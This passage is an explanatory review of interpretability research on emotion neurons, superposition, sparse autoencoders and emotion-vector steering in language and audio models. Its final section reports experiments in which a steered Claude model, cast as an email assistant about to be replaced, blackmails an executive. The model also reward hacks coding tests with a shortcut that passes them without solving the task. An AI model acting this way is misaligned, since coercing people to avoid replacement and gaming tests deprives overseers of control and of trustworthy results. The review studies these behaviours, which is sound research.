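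Zheng and colleagues responded with an "adaptive" method, which takes the 10 percent of neurons whose average activation differs most between the target emotion and the rest, and weakens them instead of zeroing them. If accuracy has not fallen, it weakens them further. Accuracy then fell for all six emotions, by 7.85 to 14.26 points. The researchers adjusted the strength on separate data, so the fall isn't a quirk of the test set. But a fall is almost certain if researchers strengthen an intervention until accuracy drops. This would be good evidence for emotion neurons only if the same procedure reduced accuracy much less for other emotions, or when applied to random neurons.

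### Do the same neurons serve several languages?

A neuron that responds to anger itself, rather than to how English speakers express it, should also matter for anger in other languages. In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) tested this on the three audio models and a fourth, MiniCPM-o 4.5. They used the margin method to choose neurons separately in eight languages: Amharic, Moroccan Arabic, Bengali, English, Italian, Mandarin, Polish and Urdu. They kept French, German, Persian and Russian for testing.

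The sets had few neurons in common. The researchers measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. It was mostly below 0.10 and peaked at about 0.16. Two sets of 100 neurons with a similarity of 0.10 share about 18. This is still far more than chance, because two random selections of 0.5 percent of the neurons would share about one in 200 of their members.

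Even so, neurons from one language often worked in others. To measure this, the researchers took the accuracy lost on an emotion when they switched off its own neurons and subtracted the average loss when they switched off other emotions' neurons. In Kimi-Audio, the difference for the English neurons was 13.0 points across the eight languages and 12.8 points in the four test languages. For the Urdu neurons, it was 13.0 and 15.0 points. Sets that share only a minority of their neurons can therefore have similar effects, even in languages that neither set came from.

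The models may have many more neurons with some preference for anger than the 0.5 percent cut-off includes, so each language's recordings would yield a somewhat different sample of them. This would be the same kind of duplication that Donnelly and Roegiest found for sentiment. Comparing the sets from two halves of a single English dataset would show how much of the mismatch is unrelated to language.

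In most cases, the neurons worked better still when the researchers chose them from all eight languages together. Their method standardises each neuron's margin within each language, then combines the results into one score:

score = μ − λσ

Here μ is the neuron's average over the languages, σ is how much it varies between them, and λ sets the penalty for that variation. With λ at 0.3, switching off the chosen neurons in Kimi-Audio gave a difference of 19.3 points in the test languages, more than switching off any single-language set. With λ at about 3, the effect was close to that of switching off random neurons. Judging each neuron by its weakest language also worked badly in most of the models. So the gain seems to come from averaging over more varied speech rather than from finding neurons that behave identically in every language.

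The researchers also estimated that between 30 percent (in Qwen2.5-Omni) and 59 percent (in MiniCPM-o) of the emotion-related variation in the neurons' activity stays the same across languages. The rest is specific to a language or to its recordings, and the researchers could not separate the two because they had only one dataset per language. The English clips come from podcasts, for example, while the Italian speakers were simulating emotions. Zhao and colleagues found that whether the emotions were acted or natural explained the similarities between datasets at least as well as how closely related the languages were.

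Some models also did too poorly to get measurably worse. MiniCPM-o answered "neutral" for nearly every neutral clip but recognised under 1 percent of the fearful ones, so switching off its fear neurons could hardly make it worse at recognising fear.

Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) studied a similar question in text in *Lost in Activations*. They used a version of XLM-R that had been further trained to classify emotions in English. XLM-R is a multilingual model that represents a sentence as a list of numbers. They recorded 768 values from the model's second-to-last layer for sentences in Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovene. These values are entries in the residual stream, so they are not the same kind of neuron as the gated units in the audio models.

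The average values for each emotion were similar across languages, with a correlation of 0.94 between Dutch and Slovene and 0.77 between Arabic and Dutch. But Singh and colleagues classed only about 15 percent of emotion-sensitive neurons as "polyglot", meaning their value exceeded 0.5 for the same emotion in all four languages. Another 35 percent were strongly active in just one language. As in the audio models, a strict cut-off makes languages look more different than the overall pattern does. A neuron with values of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.45 would not count as polyglot, even though its values are similar in all four languages.

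Sadness seemed to depend on a few neurons that stood out sharply, while joy was spread over many. Singh and colleagues suggest ablation as a next step, but they didn't switch any neurons off, so these results have the same limits as the recordings in the previous section.

### Emotion circuits and the ablation curve

The tests so far measured how well a model recognises someone else's emotion. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked at how a model produces emotional text. They gave Llama-3.2-3B descriptions of 480 everyday events, such as a team's successful brainstorming session, and told it to reply in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust.

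They recorded the residual stream at the end of each prompt. For each event, they subtracted the average over the six emotions to remove what the six prompts have in common. They then averaged the anger results over all the events and scaled this average to length 1, which gave an anger direction for each layer. To compute the model's anger score, they projected its residual stream onto each layer's anger direction and added up the values.

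To find the neurons that produce this score, the researchers used the fact that each neuron adds its own list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. If h is the stream before a layer's neurons act, h′ the stream afterwards, gⱼ the activation of neuron j, wⱼ its list of numbers and v the anger direction, then:

v · h′ = v · h + Σⱼ gⱼ (wⱼ · v)

Each term in the sum is one neuron's contribution to the anger score. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in each layer by their average contribution, set the top k in every layer to zero, and measured how much the score fell on new events. They tried values of k from 2 to 128. The score fell sharply by k = 4 and then levelled off, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. They concluded that "only a few neurons dominate emotion expression".

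Part of this result follows from arithmetic. Removing a neuron lowers the score in its own layer by exactly its contribution, and the researchers removed the neurons with the largest average contributions first. Suppose the contributions in one layer are 8, 5, 2, 1 and 1, with the others near zero. Removing the top two lowers the score by 13, the top four by 16, and all five by 17. Removing neurons in this order always gives a curve that is steepest at the start. Random neurons mostly have small contributions, so removing them was bound to have little effect.

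The experiment shows that the ranking holds for new events, and that in this model a small share of the neurons makes most of the measurable difference. That share is larger than "k = 4" suggests, because k = 4 means four neurons in each of the model's 28 layers, or 112 for each emotion.

The flat part of the curve shows only that removing more neurons barely changes the score, not that the emotion has gone. The remaining score may come from attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers also zeroed the neurons only at the end of the prompt, and judged the effect by the score rather than by the reply. The model could still process the instruction to reply in anger, and may well have followed it. Having people rate the replies would give a measure that doesn't depend on the direction used to choose the neurons.

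The curve also looks different in the second model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B. These are the changes in its scores:

| Neurons removed per layer (k) | Anger | Happiness | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −171 | −260 | −0.4 |
| 16 | −397 | −403 | −1.3 |
| 64 | −566 | −553 | −5.1 |
| 128 | −657 | −636 | −9.8 |
| 512 | −837 | −796 | −41.7 |

Qwen's anger score does not level off, although Wang and colleagues describe the pattern as the same. At k = 4, the score has fallen by only a fifth as much as it has at k = 512. Each doubling of k between 2 and 512 lowers it by 68 to 125 points. Each additional neuron matters less than the earlier ones, but there are many more of them, so the contributions in Qwen are spread much more widely than the Llama result would suggest. Qwen is the larger model, but the two come from different developers, so the difference may have nothing to do with size.

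Their final experiment does measure the replies. For each emotion, they combined the top-ranked neurons and attention heads from all layers into what they call a circuit. They then removed the instruction to be emotional and shifted each part of the circuit by the amount it normally differs for that emotion. GPT-4o-mini judged that 99.65 percent of Llama's replies matched the target emotion in style. When they instead added the emotion direction to the residual stream, without choosing individual neurons, 91.22 percent matched.

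This is much better evidence that the selected parts can produce emotional writing, even though the judge knew which emotion to look for. It doesn't show that the neurons alone could do this, because the circuit includes attention heads. The circuits for different emotions had few neurons in common but shared many attention heads. Results were also far less consistent in Qwen, where circuits at double strength succeeded 66 percent of the time on average, from 18 percent for anger to 100 percent for disgust.

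### From expressing an emotion to acting on it

Some of the audio models can also speak, so researchers can run a similar test on how they express emotion. In *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) changed emotion neurons in three such models as the models generated speech. The speech moved closer to the target emotion, including for speakers not used to find the neurons, and human evaluation supported the result.

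The main limitation of all these studies is that the model's task was itself about emotion. It had to name the emotion in a voice, reply in a certain style or speak in a certain tone. An actor can do all of these without being angry or making angry decisions. In terms of the four claims set out earlier, the better studies show that certain groups of neurons respond to emotional content and that changing them changes one kind of behaviour, but not that these neurons hold a lasting state or influence what the model does when emotion is not the subject.

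Testing this would require a task with no emotional question. Researchers could amplify a model's fear neurons while it chooses between a safe investment and a risky one, or while it decides whether to admit a mistake in its own code. If the model became more cautious, the neurons' effect would be closer to that of fear in people. Sofroniew and colleagues have run similar experiments on Claude, but they steered emotion directions instead of individual neurons.

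Since a neuron can have several roles, such a test would also need to check unrelated abilities. The audio studies checked whether switching off anger neurons made the model worse at recognizing other emotions, but not whether it could still transcribe the clip or answer a question about it.

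## Why many concepts share the same neurons

A neuron that helps recognise anger may also respond to text about cars, or to some point of grammar. Such polysemantic neurons seem even more common in language models than in CLIP. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons in large language models rarely seem to correspond to a single clean feature.

### The top-example illusion

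Researchers usually name a neuron by reading the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading this can be in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through Google's language model BERT and recorded the 768 numbers its final layer produced to represent each sentence, treating each number as a neuron.

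Neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each of three collections of text. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. Those from novels described characters taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Someone who saw only one of these collections could have confidently reached the wrong conclusion about what the neuron represented.

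To see how common this was, two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were a neuron's top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets from neurons, compared with 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. The patterns were therefore real, but each neuron had an average of 2.5 different ones across the four collections. Both annotators also found patterns in 82 percent of the sets from random directions, which weight all 768 numbers arbitrarily.

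The explanation is partly geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection of sentences covers only a small part of the language, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Similarly, most people in Italy's northernmost towns speak German, and Australia's northernmost towns are tropical, but "north" means neither "German-speaking" nor "tropical".

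The 768 numbers are entries in the residual stream, where there was little reason to expect single entries to be meaningful. Neurons inside a layer, like those in the audio studies, are more likely to be meaningful. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next word may avoid the illusion, because their role is more likely to stay the same across contexts. Its examples came from varied text, but it acknowledges that a neuron's top examples could still all come from one kind of writing. A good safeguard for emotion neurons is to choose them with one dataset and test them on another, as Zhao and colleagues did for speech.

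### Three features in two neurons

Superposition, in which features share neurons, would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues studied when it occurs in very small networks, which compress a list of features x into a shorter list h and then try to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W contains one direction for each feature, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that there are three features, fear, cookery and football, but only two neurons. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

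- fear: (1, 0)
- cookery: (−0.5, 0.87)
- football: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's value by the matching entry in that feature's direction and adds the results. With the offsets at zero, this gives:

| Active in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Fear readout | Cookery readout | Football readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cookery | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
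| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Fear and cookery | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

When only fear is active, the readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zeros, so the network recovers the original features exactly. When fear and cookery are both active, the neurons hold the sum of the two directions. The readouts for fear and cookery are then 0.5 each, and ReLU turns the −1 for football into zero. If all three features are active, their directions cancel out and all three readouts are zero.

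Neuron 2 responds to both cookery and football, with opposite signs. A researcher who recorded it only on recipes and travel writing would probably call it a cookery neuron. Neuron 1 looks more like a fear neuron. Ablation would seem to confirm this, because setting the neuron to zero removes the fear readout completely, while a cookery text still gives a cookery readout of 0.75. The audio studies treated a similar result as evidence for emotion neurons. But neuron 1 also carries part of the information about cookery and football.

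Neuron 1 looks like a fear neuron only because of how the triangle is oriented. Rotating all three directions by 30 degrees leaves every readout the same, but fear becomes (0.87, 0.5) and cookery becomes (−0.87, 0.5). Neuron 1 then responds to fear and cookery with opposite signs, and neuron 2 responds to all three features.

In many layers, a function like ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations would change the layer's output. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a "privileged basis", which encourages features to line up with individual neurons during training. In superposition, however, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so they cannot all have their own neuron. The balance between these two effects may explain why some networks have recognisable emotion neurons alongside many polysemantic ones.

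### When sharing neurons pays off

Sharing neurons causes more error when features occur together more often. Suppose each of the three features is active in 5 percent of texts, independently of the others. Two or more will be active in only about 0.7 percent of texts, so the triangle rarely causes mistakes. Its average squared error, summed over the three features, is about 0.004. If the network instead gave fear and cookery a neuron each and ignored football, the error would be 0.05. But if each feature were active in half of all texts, the triangle's error would be 0.56, which is more than the 0.5 from ignoring football.

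Elhage and colleagues saw the same kind of change when they trained networks to store five features, some more important than others, in two neurons. When the features were always active, the networks represented only the two most important ones and kept them separate. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, they stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In related experiments, networks switched abruptly from one arrangement to another.

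This suggests that a concept is more likely to get its own neuron if it matters for the network's task and comes up often. Sentiment in product reviews meets both conditions, whereas jealousy comes up in few of the pictures CLIP learned from. A later toy-model study, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), also found that more frequent features tend to be better represented.

The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, while features that always occurred together tended to be at right angles, or side by side if there was too little room. Joy and terror seldom occur in the same sentence, so a network might store them in opposite directions just to save space. A neuron that was high for joy and low for terror would then look like a valence neuron,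 even if the network represented the two as separate concepts.

These networks are tiny and trained on artificial data, and the researchers say it is very unclear how far the results apply to real ones. The experiments show that superposition can occur and under what conditions, but they don't measure how much of it occurs in a chatbot.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

The most popular method for finding a network's feature directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has two parts. For an activation x, the encoder works out how active each feature is:

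fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its activity:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here eᵢ is the list of weights that the encoder uses to detect feature i, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and bᵢ and c are offsets. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the loss:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use hundreds of thousands of features for every word, and few of them would mean anything. The penalty multiplies each feature's activity by the length of its direction, |dᵢ|, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the activities tiny and the directions very long. The autoencoder receives no labels, so researchers have to work out afterward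 what each feature means.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three of these autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the model's activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65 percent of the features were "dead", meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million words or word pieces.

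The researchers also checked whether the features simply corresponded to individual neurons. For each feature in a random sample from the smallest dictionary, they searched all the neurons in the earlier layers for the one whose activations correlated most strongly with the feature's. For 82 percent of the features, that correlation was 0.3 or less. A random sample of neurons was also considerably harder to interpret than a random sample of features. Looking for concepts one neuron at a time in this model would therefore miss most of what the autoencoder found.

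One of the better-tested features responds to errors in computer code. It activated when a program misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt", in three programming languages, but not when the same misspelling appeared in an English sentence. It also activated for other mistakes, such as dividing by zero. When the researchers increased the feature's activation on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they reduced it on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. These tests are much stronger evidence than a list of the inputs that activate the feature most, because they could have proved the researchers' description wrong and they showed that the feature affects the model's output as expected.

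### Emotion features

In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used existing autoencoders to look for emotion features in versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3. For each of 26 emotions in English and Chinese, they took up to ten closely related words, such as "joyful" and "joyous" for joy, and collected every feature that those words activated.

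For English, this gave 8,249 features in Gemma, about half of its dictionary of 16,384. Half of a language model's features are unlikely to be about emotion, so many of these probably respond to parts of speech, word endings or anything else the chosen words have in common. The collection is better described as all the features that are active when the model reads emotion words.

The features shared by the English and Chinese collections contain information about emotion. The researchers used them to predict how pleasant (valence) and how intense (arousal) people had rated thousands of words. These features did about as well as the full dictionary and better than the features that were in neither collection. They predicted valence better than arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues as an earlier case in which these two dimensions organise a model's emotion space.

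Wu and colleagues steered the models with only a small fraction of the features they had found. For example, the words for fear activated 986 features in Gemma, and they kept 45. They asked the models to write a sentence about each of 400 neutral words, and a separate classifier scored the emotion. The more strongly they steered, the higher the target emotion scored. When they steered Gemma towards anger and asked it to react to a moving painting, its answer began "This isn't art, it's an insult!" The selected features can clearly change a model's tone, but since the researchers added dozens of them together, the result is weak evidence about any one of them.

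Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, were more selective. They had seven Gemma and Llama models classify 9,870 short texts as anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise or disgust. The writers of the texts had labelled their own emotions. The researchers zeroed candidate features one at a time and kept those that mainly affected the score for particular emotions. They then looked for the smallest group that had nearly the full effect, which averaged 3.3 features per layer for each emotion.

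Even a method designed to find features with one meaning each can find several features for the same emotion. Fear depended on the fewest features, each with a strong effect. Disgust depended on more features with weaker effects, and these often activated together with the anger features, which may be why models confuse the two emotions. In some models, the disgust features divided into those for physical contamination and those for breaches of social norms.

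In Gemma 2 9B, zeroing the selected features in one of the last layers changed up to about 80 percent of previously correct answers, while doing so in the earliest layer with emotion features changed fewer than 20 percent. Shu and colleagues think emotion information becomes more concentrated as the model approaches its answer. But some of the late features might represent the word "fear" that the model is about to produce, rather than the fear in the text. Giving the model the same texts with numbered answers instead of emotion words would help distinguish the two possibilities.

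Emotion features also appear in models that generate speech. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports that only a small share of the features in one such model became noticeably more active for emotional speech. Its steering experiments used six features for each emotion.

Some labels rest on much weaker evidence. In *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) picked two text-related features extracted from CLIP and described one as "strong emotion". Its top captions included one calling a sinkhole terrifying, but also one about choosing a cat tree and another about where to show off one's nails. Several of these captions are just emphatic, so the feature might respond to exclamations and superlatives. With only eight captions as evidence, the label could easily be another case of the top-example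 illusion.

### Goal-related features

Templeton and colleagues also found features related to deception, power-seeking and sycophancy, which is the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. They report that changing these features affected what the model wrote. A power-seeking feature need not be a goal of the model, since a model needs some representation of power-seeking to summarise *Macbeth*. The researchers warn against reading too much into the existence of such features, because a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.

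Steering also does not show whether a feature represents a goal. The researchers say that steering with features could change the model's stated goals, but also what it said it was. When they fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. If a power-seeking feature makes a model say that it wants power, this may be the same effect. It would not show that the model plans to gain power, as it would if power were an internally represented goal.

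### Do the features belong to the network?

A common criticism of sparse autoencoders is that their features depend on the size of the dictionary. The toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a dictionary has only the three directions in the triangle. Rebuilding the activation for a text about fear and cookery then requires the fear and cookery features, each at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A larger dictionary could add a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), for frightening cookery, and rebuild the same activation with that feature alone, for a penalty of λ. If such texts are common enough, training will favour the fourth feature, even though the network represents them only by combining fear and cookery.

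*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) breaks down a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. A researcher's "guilt" feature might likewise be a combination of sadness and wrongdoing, and whether it appears at all could depend on the autoencoder's dictionary. Templeton and colleagues also found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries to get their own features. Failing to find a jealousy feature is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't represent jealousy.

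Researchers can reply that their conclusions need not depend on individual features. Wu and colleagues predicted human ratings using six autoencoders for each model, covering different layers and dictionary sizes, and got consistent results. This is a good defense of general claims about emotion, but it does not help someone who wants to count a model's emotions or identify a single correct feature for fear.

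Autoencoders have also done poorly against simple probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on many classification tasks, including ones with few examples or incorrect labels. Adding autoencoder features to the available methods gave no consistent advantage. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reported in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* that ordinary probes were better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, particularly for unfamiliar kinds of request. They decided to make autoencoder research a lower priority.

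These results matter for anyone who wants an emotion detector, but a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. An autoencoder can find features that nobody thought to look for, such as the one for errors in code, and the comparisons with probes do not test this use. Researchers also still use autoencoders. Shu and colleagues, for example, relied on Gemma Scope 2, a newer collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models.

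Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. The resulting features scored about as interpretable as those from trained models in an automated test. Even a random network will usually produce similar activations each time it reads the word "terrified", so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. This result calls for caution, as does Bolukbasi's finding that random directions produced patterns as often as the neurons did.

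An easily described feature is therefore not evidence that the network has learned a concept. But some of the other evidence would be hard to reproduce in a random network. A random network outputs gibberish, so raising a feature's activation could not make it predict a plausible error message for correct code. The predictions of human ratings would probably fail too, because nothing in random weights would make the network represent "dread" and "terror" similarly. Repeating Wu's experiment on an untrained model would be an easy way to check.

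Researchers usually know which emotions they are looking for and can produce many labelled examples of them. This may be why Sofroniew and colleagues computed their emotion vectors directly from labelled stories instead of searching a dictionary of features. Goals are harder to label because nobody knows in advance which outcomes a model might have learned to favour. A method that needs no labels would therefore be more useful for finding goals, if its features proved reliable.

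## Emotion directions in a large language model

The neuron studies described so far asked a model to recognise or express an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues also tested a model on tasks that were not about emotion. They computed a direction for each of 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then added or subtracted some of these directions while the model chose between activities, read a company's emails or tried to solve a programming problem. The results are good evidence that emotion representations can change a model's decisions, but it is less clear exactly what the directions represent.

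### From stories to vectors

The researchers began with 100 premises, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice or a neighbour wanting to install a fence. For each premise and each emotion word, Claude wrote twelve one-paragraph stories about a character who felt that emotion. This gave 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms. In one "nervous" story, a man instead keeps wiping his palms on his jeans while he wonders what to do with a package addressed to someone else.

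The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its residual stream. They averaged the values over each story from the 50th token onwards (a token is a word or a piece of one), since the emotion should be apparent by then. The vector for an emotion e is

vₑ = mₑ − m

where mₑ is the average for the stories about e, and m is the average over all the emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction.

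Some of the remaining differences had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce these, the researchers recorded the model's activations on dialogues without any emotional content and found the main directions along which they varied, taking enough of them to account for half of the variation. They then removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along these directions:

vₑ′ = vₑ − Σₖ (uₖ · vₑ) uₖ

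Each uₖ is one of the directions from the neutral dialogues, scaled to length 1. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, the average for "terrified" stories is (5, 3), and the average over all emotions is (3, 2). The vector for "terrified" is then (5, 3) − (3, 2) = (2, 1). If neutral dialogues vary mainly in the second number, perhaps because it tracks how formal the text is, then u is (0, 1) and the cleaned vector is (2, 0).

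This procedure produces a vector for any word, so a "jealous" vector is not a finding in itself. Sofroniew and colleagues say that the same method could extract many other concepts, and they don't claim that emotions have a special status in the model. The vectors also depend on the stories Claude writes about, for example, jealous people, and these may portray jealousy differently from ordinary text.

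### What the vectors respond to

In one early test, the researchers wrote twelve messages that implied an emotion without naming it. One user had been unemployed for 18 months and had just received an eviction notice, and another was hiding from a burglar and had a nearly dead phone. The vectors identified the intended emotions well. The "loving" vector was active for all twelve messages, which the researchers attribute to Claude's tendency to give a caring reply.

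The Tylenol prompt described earlier belongs to a set in which only a number changes. In a simpler version, a user reports taking some amount of Tylenol for back pain. As the amount rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. Averages of static word vectors identified emotions in stories surprisingly well, but they would barely change between two prompts that differ in a single number, so the words alone don't easily explain this result. The model had to combine the number with the name of the drug to respond as it did.

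Other prompts show where in the network this happens. In one pair, a user says their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the early layers, the "happy" vector's activation differed mainly at the word "hard" or "good". In the late layers, the difference carried over into the description of the party and was still large just before Claude's reply. In another test, users said they were feeling or not feeling an emotion. The emotion vector's activation was much the same for both in the early layers, but in the late layers it fell almost to zero when the user denied the emotion. Early layers therefore seem to represent the emotional associations of individual words, while later layers reflect context.

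The vectors' values also help predict what the model is about to write. In the format the researchers used, each reply follows the word "Assistant" and a colon. Across eight prompts, the values at that colon had a correlation of 0.87 with the average values over the reply, compared with 0.59 for the values at the end of the user's message. Eight prompts is a small sample, but the result fits the Tylenol test, where the "terrified" vector had a high value although the user felt great.

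### How well the layout replicates

Sofroniew and colleagues had found that the two main directions among their vectors correlated with human ratings of valence and arousal. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated this analysis on Google's Gemma 2 27B. He used the version that Google had trained only to predict text, without any training as an assistant, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set of 205,200 stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) covers two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with stories that the models generated. These are the correlations:

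| Model | First direction and valence | Second direction and arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | at most 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | at most 0.45 |

The figures for the two smaller models come from whichever layer gave the best result, so they look slightly better than they should, but valence still replicates well. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a layout based on valence and arousal in three other models, using a different method that relies on distances between representations.

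Arousal is less reliable. Although the correlation in Gemma 2 27B matched Claude's, Hollowell did not count it as a replication, because it appeared only with the full set of 171 emotions and in later layers. In the two smaller models, the correlation depended on the source of the stories, and it was below 0.21 in both models when the stories came from Apertus.

Hollowell also looked at Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent tokens before the model takes any context into account. The correlation with valence was already 0.48 at this point, while the correlation with arousal was only 0.18. Much of the layout therefore reflects which words resemble each other, as Sofroniew and colleagues had expected.

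Hollowell also ran Gemma on ordinary documents and found that at least 52 percent of the vectors reached their highest value on tokens that don't express a concept by themselves. Even in documents that contained the emotion word, the highest value fell on that word only 6.1 percent of the time. This need not be a fault, since earlier research had found that language models summarise sentiment at neutral positions such as punctuation marks. But people who read emotions token by token may learn little about why a vector is active from the token where its value is highest.

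### Choosing between activities

To find out whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between every pair of 64 activities, presenting each pair in both orders. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by whom they beat. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583.

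The researchers also measured the vectors while Claude read a question about how it would feel about each activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector had a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings, and activation of the "hostile" vector had a correlation of −0.74. But the highest-rated activity, openly admitting uncertainty, hardly activated the "blissful" vector (0.004). Doing work that Claude finds boring activated it much more (0.023) but was rated only 1159.

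A correlation like this could arise even if the vectors had no influence on the ratings. Descriptions of stalking and fraud contain hostile content, and Anthropic trained Claude to refuse such requests, so the "hostile" vector would be associated with low ratings anyway. To test for influence, the researchers steered the model by adding an emotion vector, at half the typical size of the residual stream, while it read the descriptions of half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of these activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen half the time against some alternative would be chosen about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" added, and about 15 percent with "hostile" added. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well each vector had predicted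 the ratings.

However, the steering was strong and may have changed how the model interpreted the activities. When the researchers asked Claude to describe defrauding elderly people with the "blissful" vector added at a strength of 0.3, Claude called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the main experiment, Claude did not mention fraud and wrote about making someone's day brighter. If the model no longer interprets an activity as fraud, choosing it more often does not show that the model has come to prefer fraud. The researchers acknowledge that strong steering may confuse the model.

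*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) describes a way to reduce this problem. For each open-weight model, the researchers capped the steering strength at a level where the text remained coherent and its valence had detectably shifted. Coherence alone would not be enough here, because Claude's cheerful reply about brightening someone's day was coherent. A better check would be to ask the steered model what the activity involves and discard any strength at which it answers incorrectly.

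### Blackmail and reward hacking

The more practically important tests used much weaker steering. In one, Claude plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles a company's email. Alex learns that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues measured how often Alex tried to blackmail him. They used an earlier, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too easily recognised the scenario as a test.

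In a second set of experiments, Claude faced seven programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. One task was to write a function that adds up a list of numbers, but one test required it to run unrealistically fast. All the lists in the tests rose in equal steps, so a simple formula could give their sums almost instantly. A program that used this formula would pass the tests but could give wrong answers for other lists. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task.

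These are the percentages of runs in which Claude blackmailed the executive or hacked the list task when the researchers steered at 5 percent of the typical size of the residual stream:

| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 30 |
| "Desperate" added | 72 | 100 |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0 | 0 |
| "Calm" added | 0 | 0 |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66 | 100 |

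The list task gave unusually clear results. Across all seven tasks, the model reward hacked about 5 percent of the time with "desperate" subtracted at 10 percent strength, and about 70 percent of the time with it added at that strength. The same change in "calm" lowered the rate from about 65 percent to about 10 percent.

None of these tasks is about emotion, so the results go beyond those for the neurons that control the tone of speech or writing. They also show that behaviour can change without a change in tone. Subtracting "calm" filled Claude's reasoning with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." But when "desperate" was added on the list task, Claude hacked the tests in composed, methodical prose, and nothing in the transcript suggested desperation.

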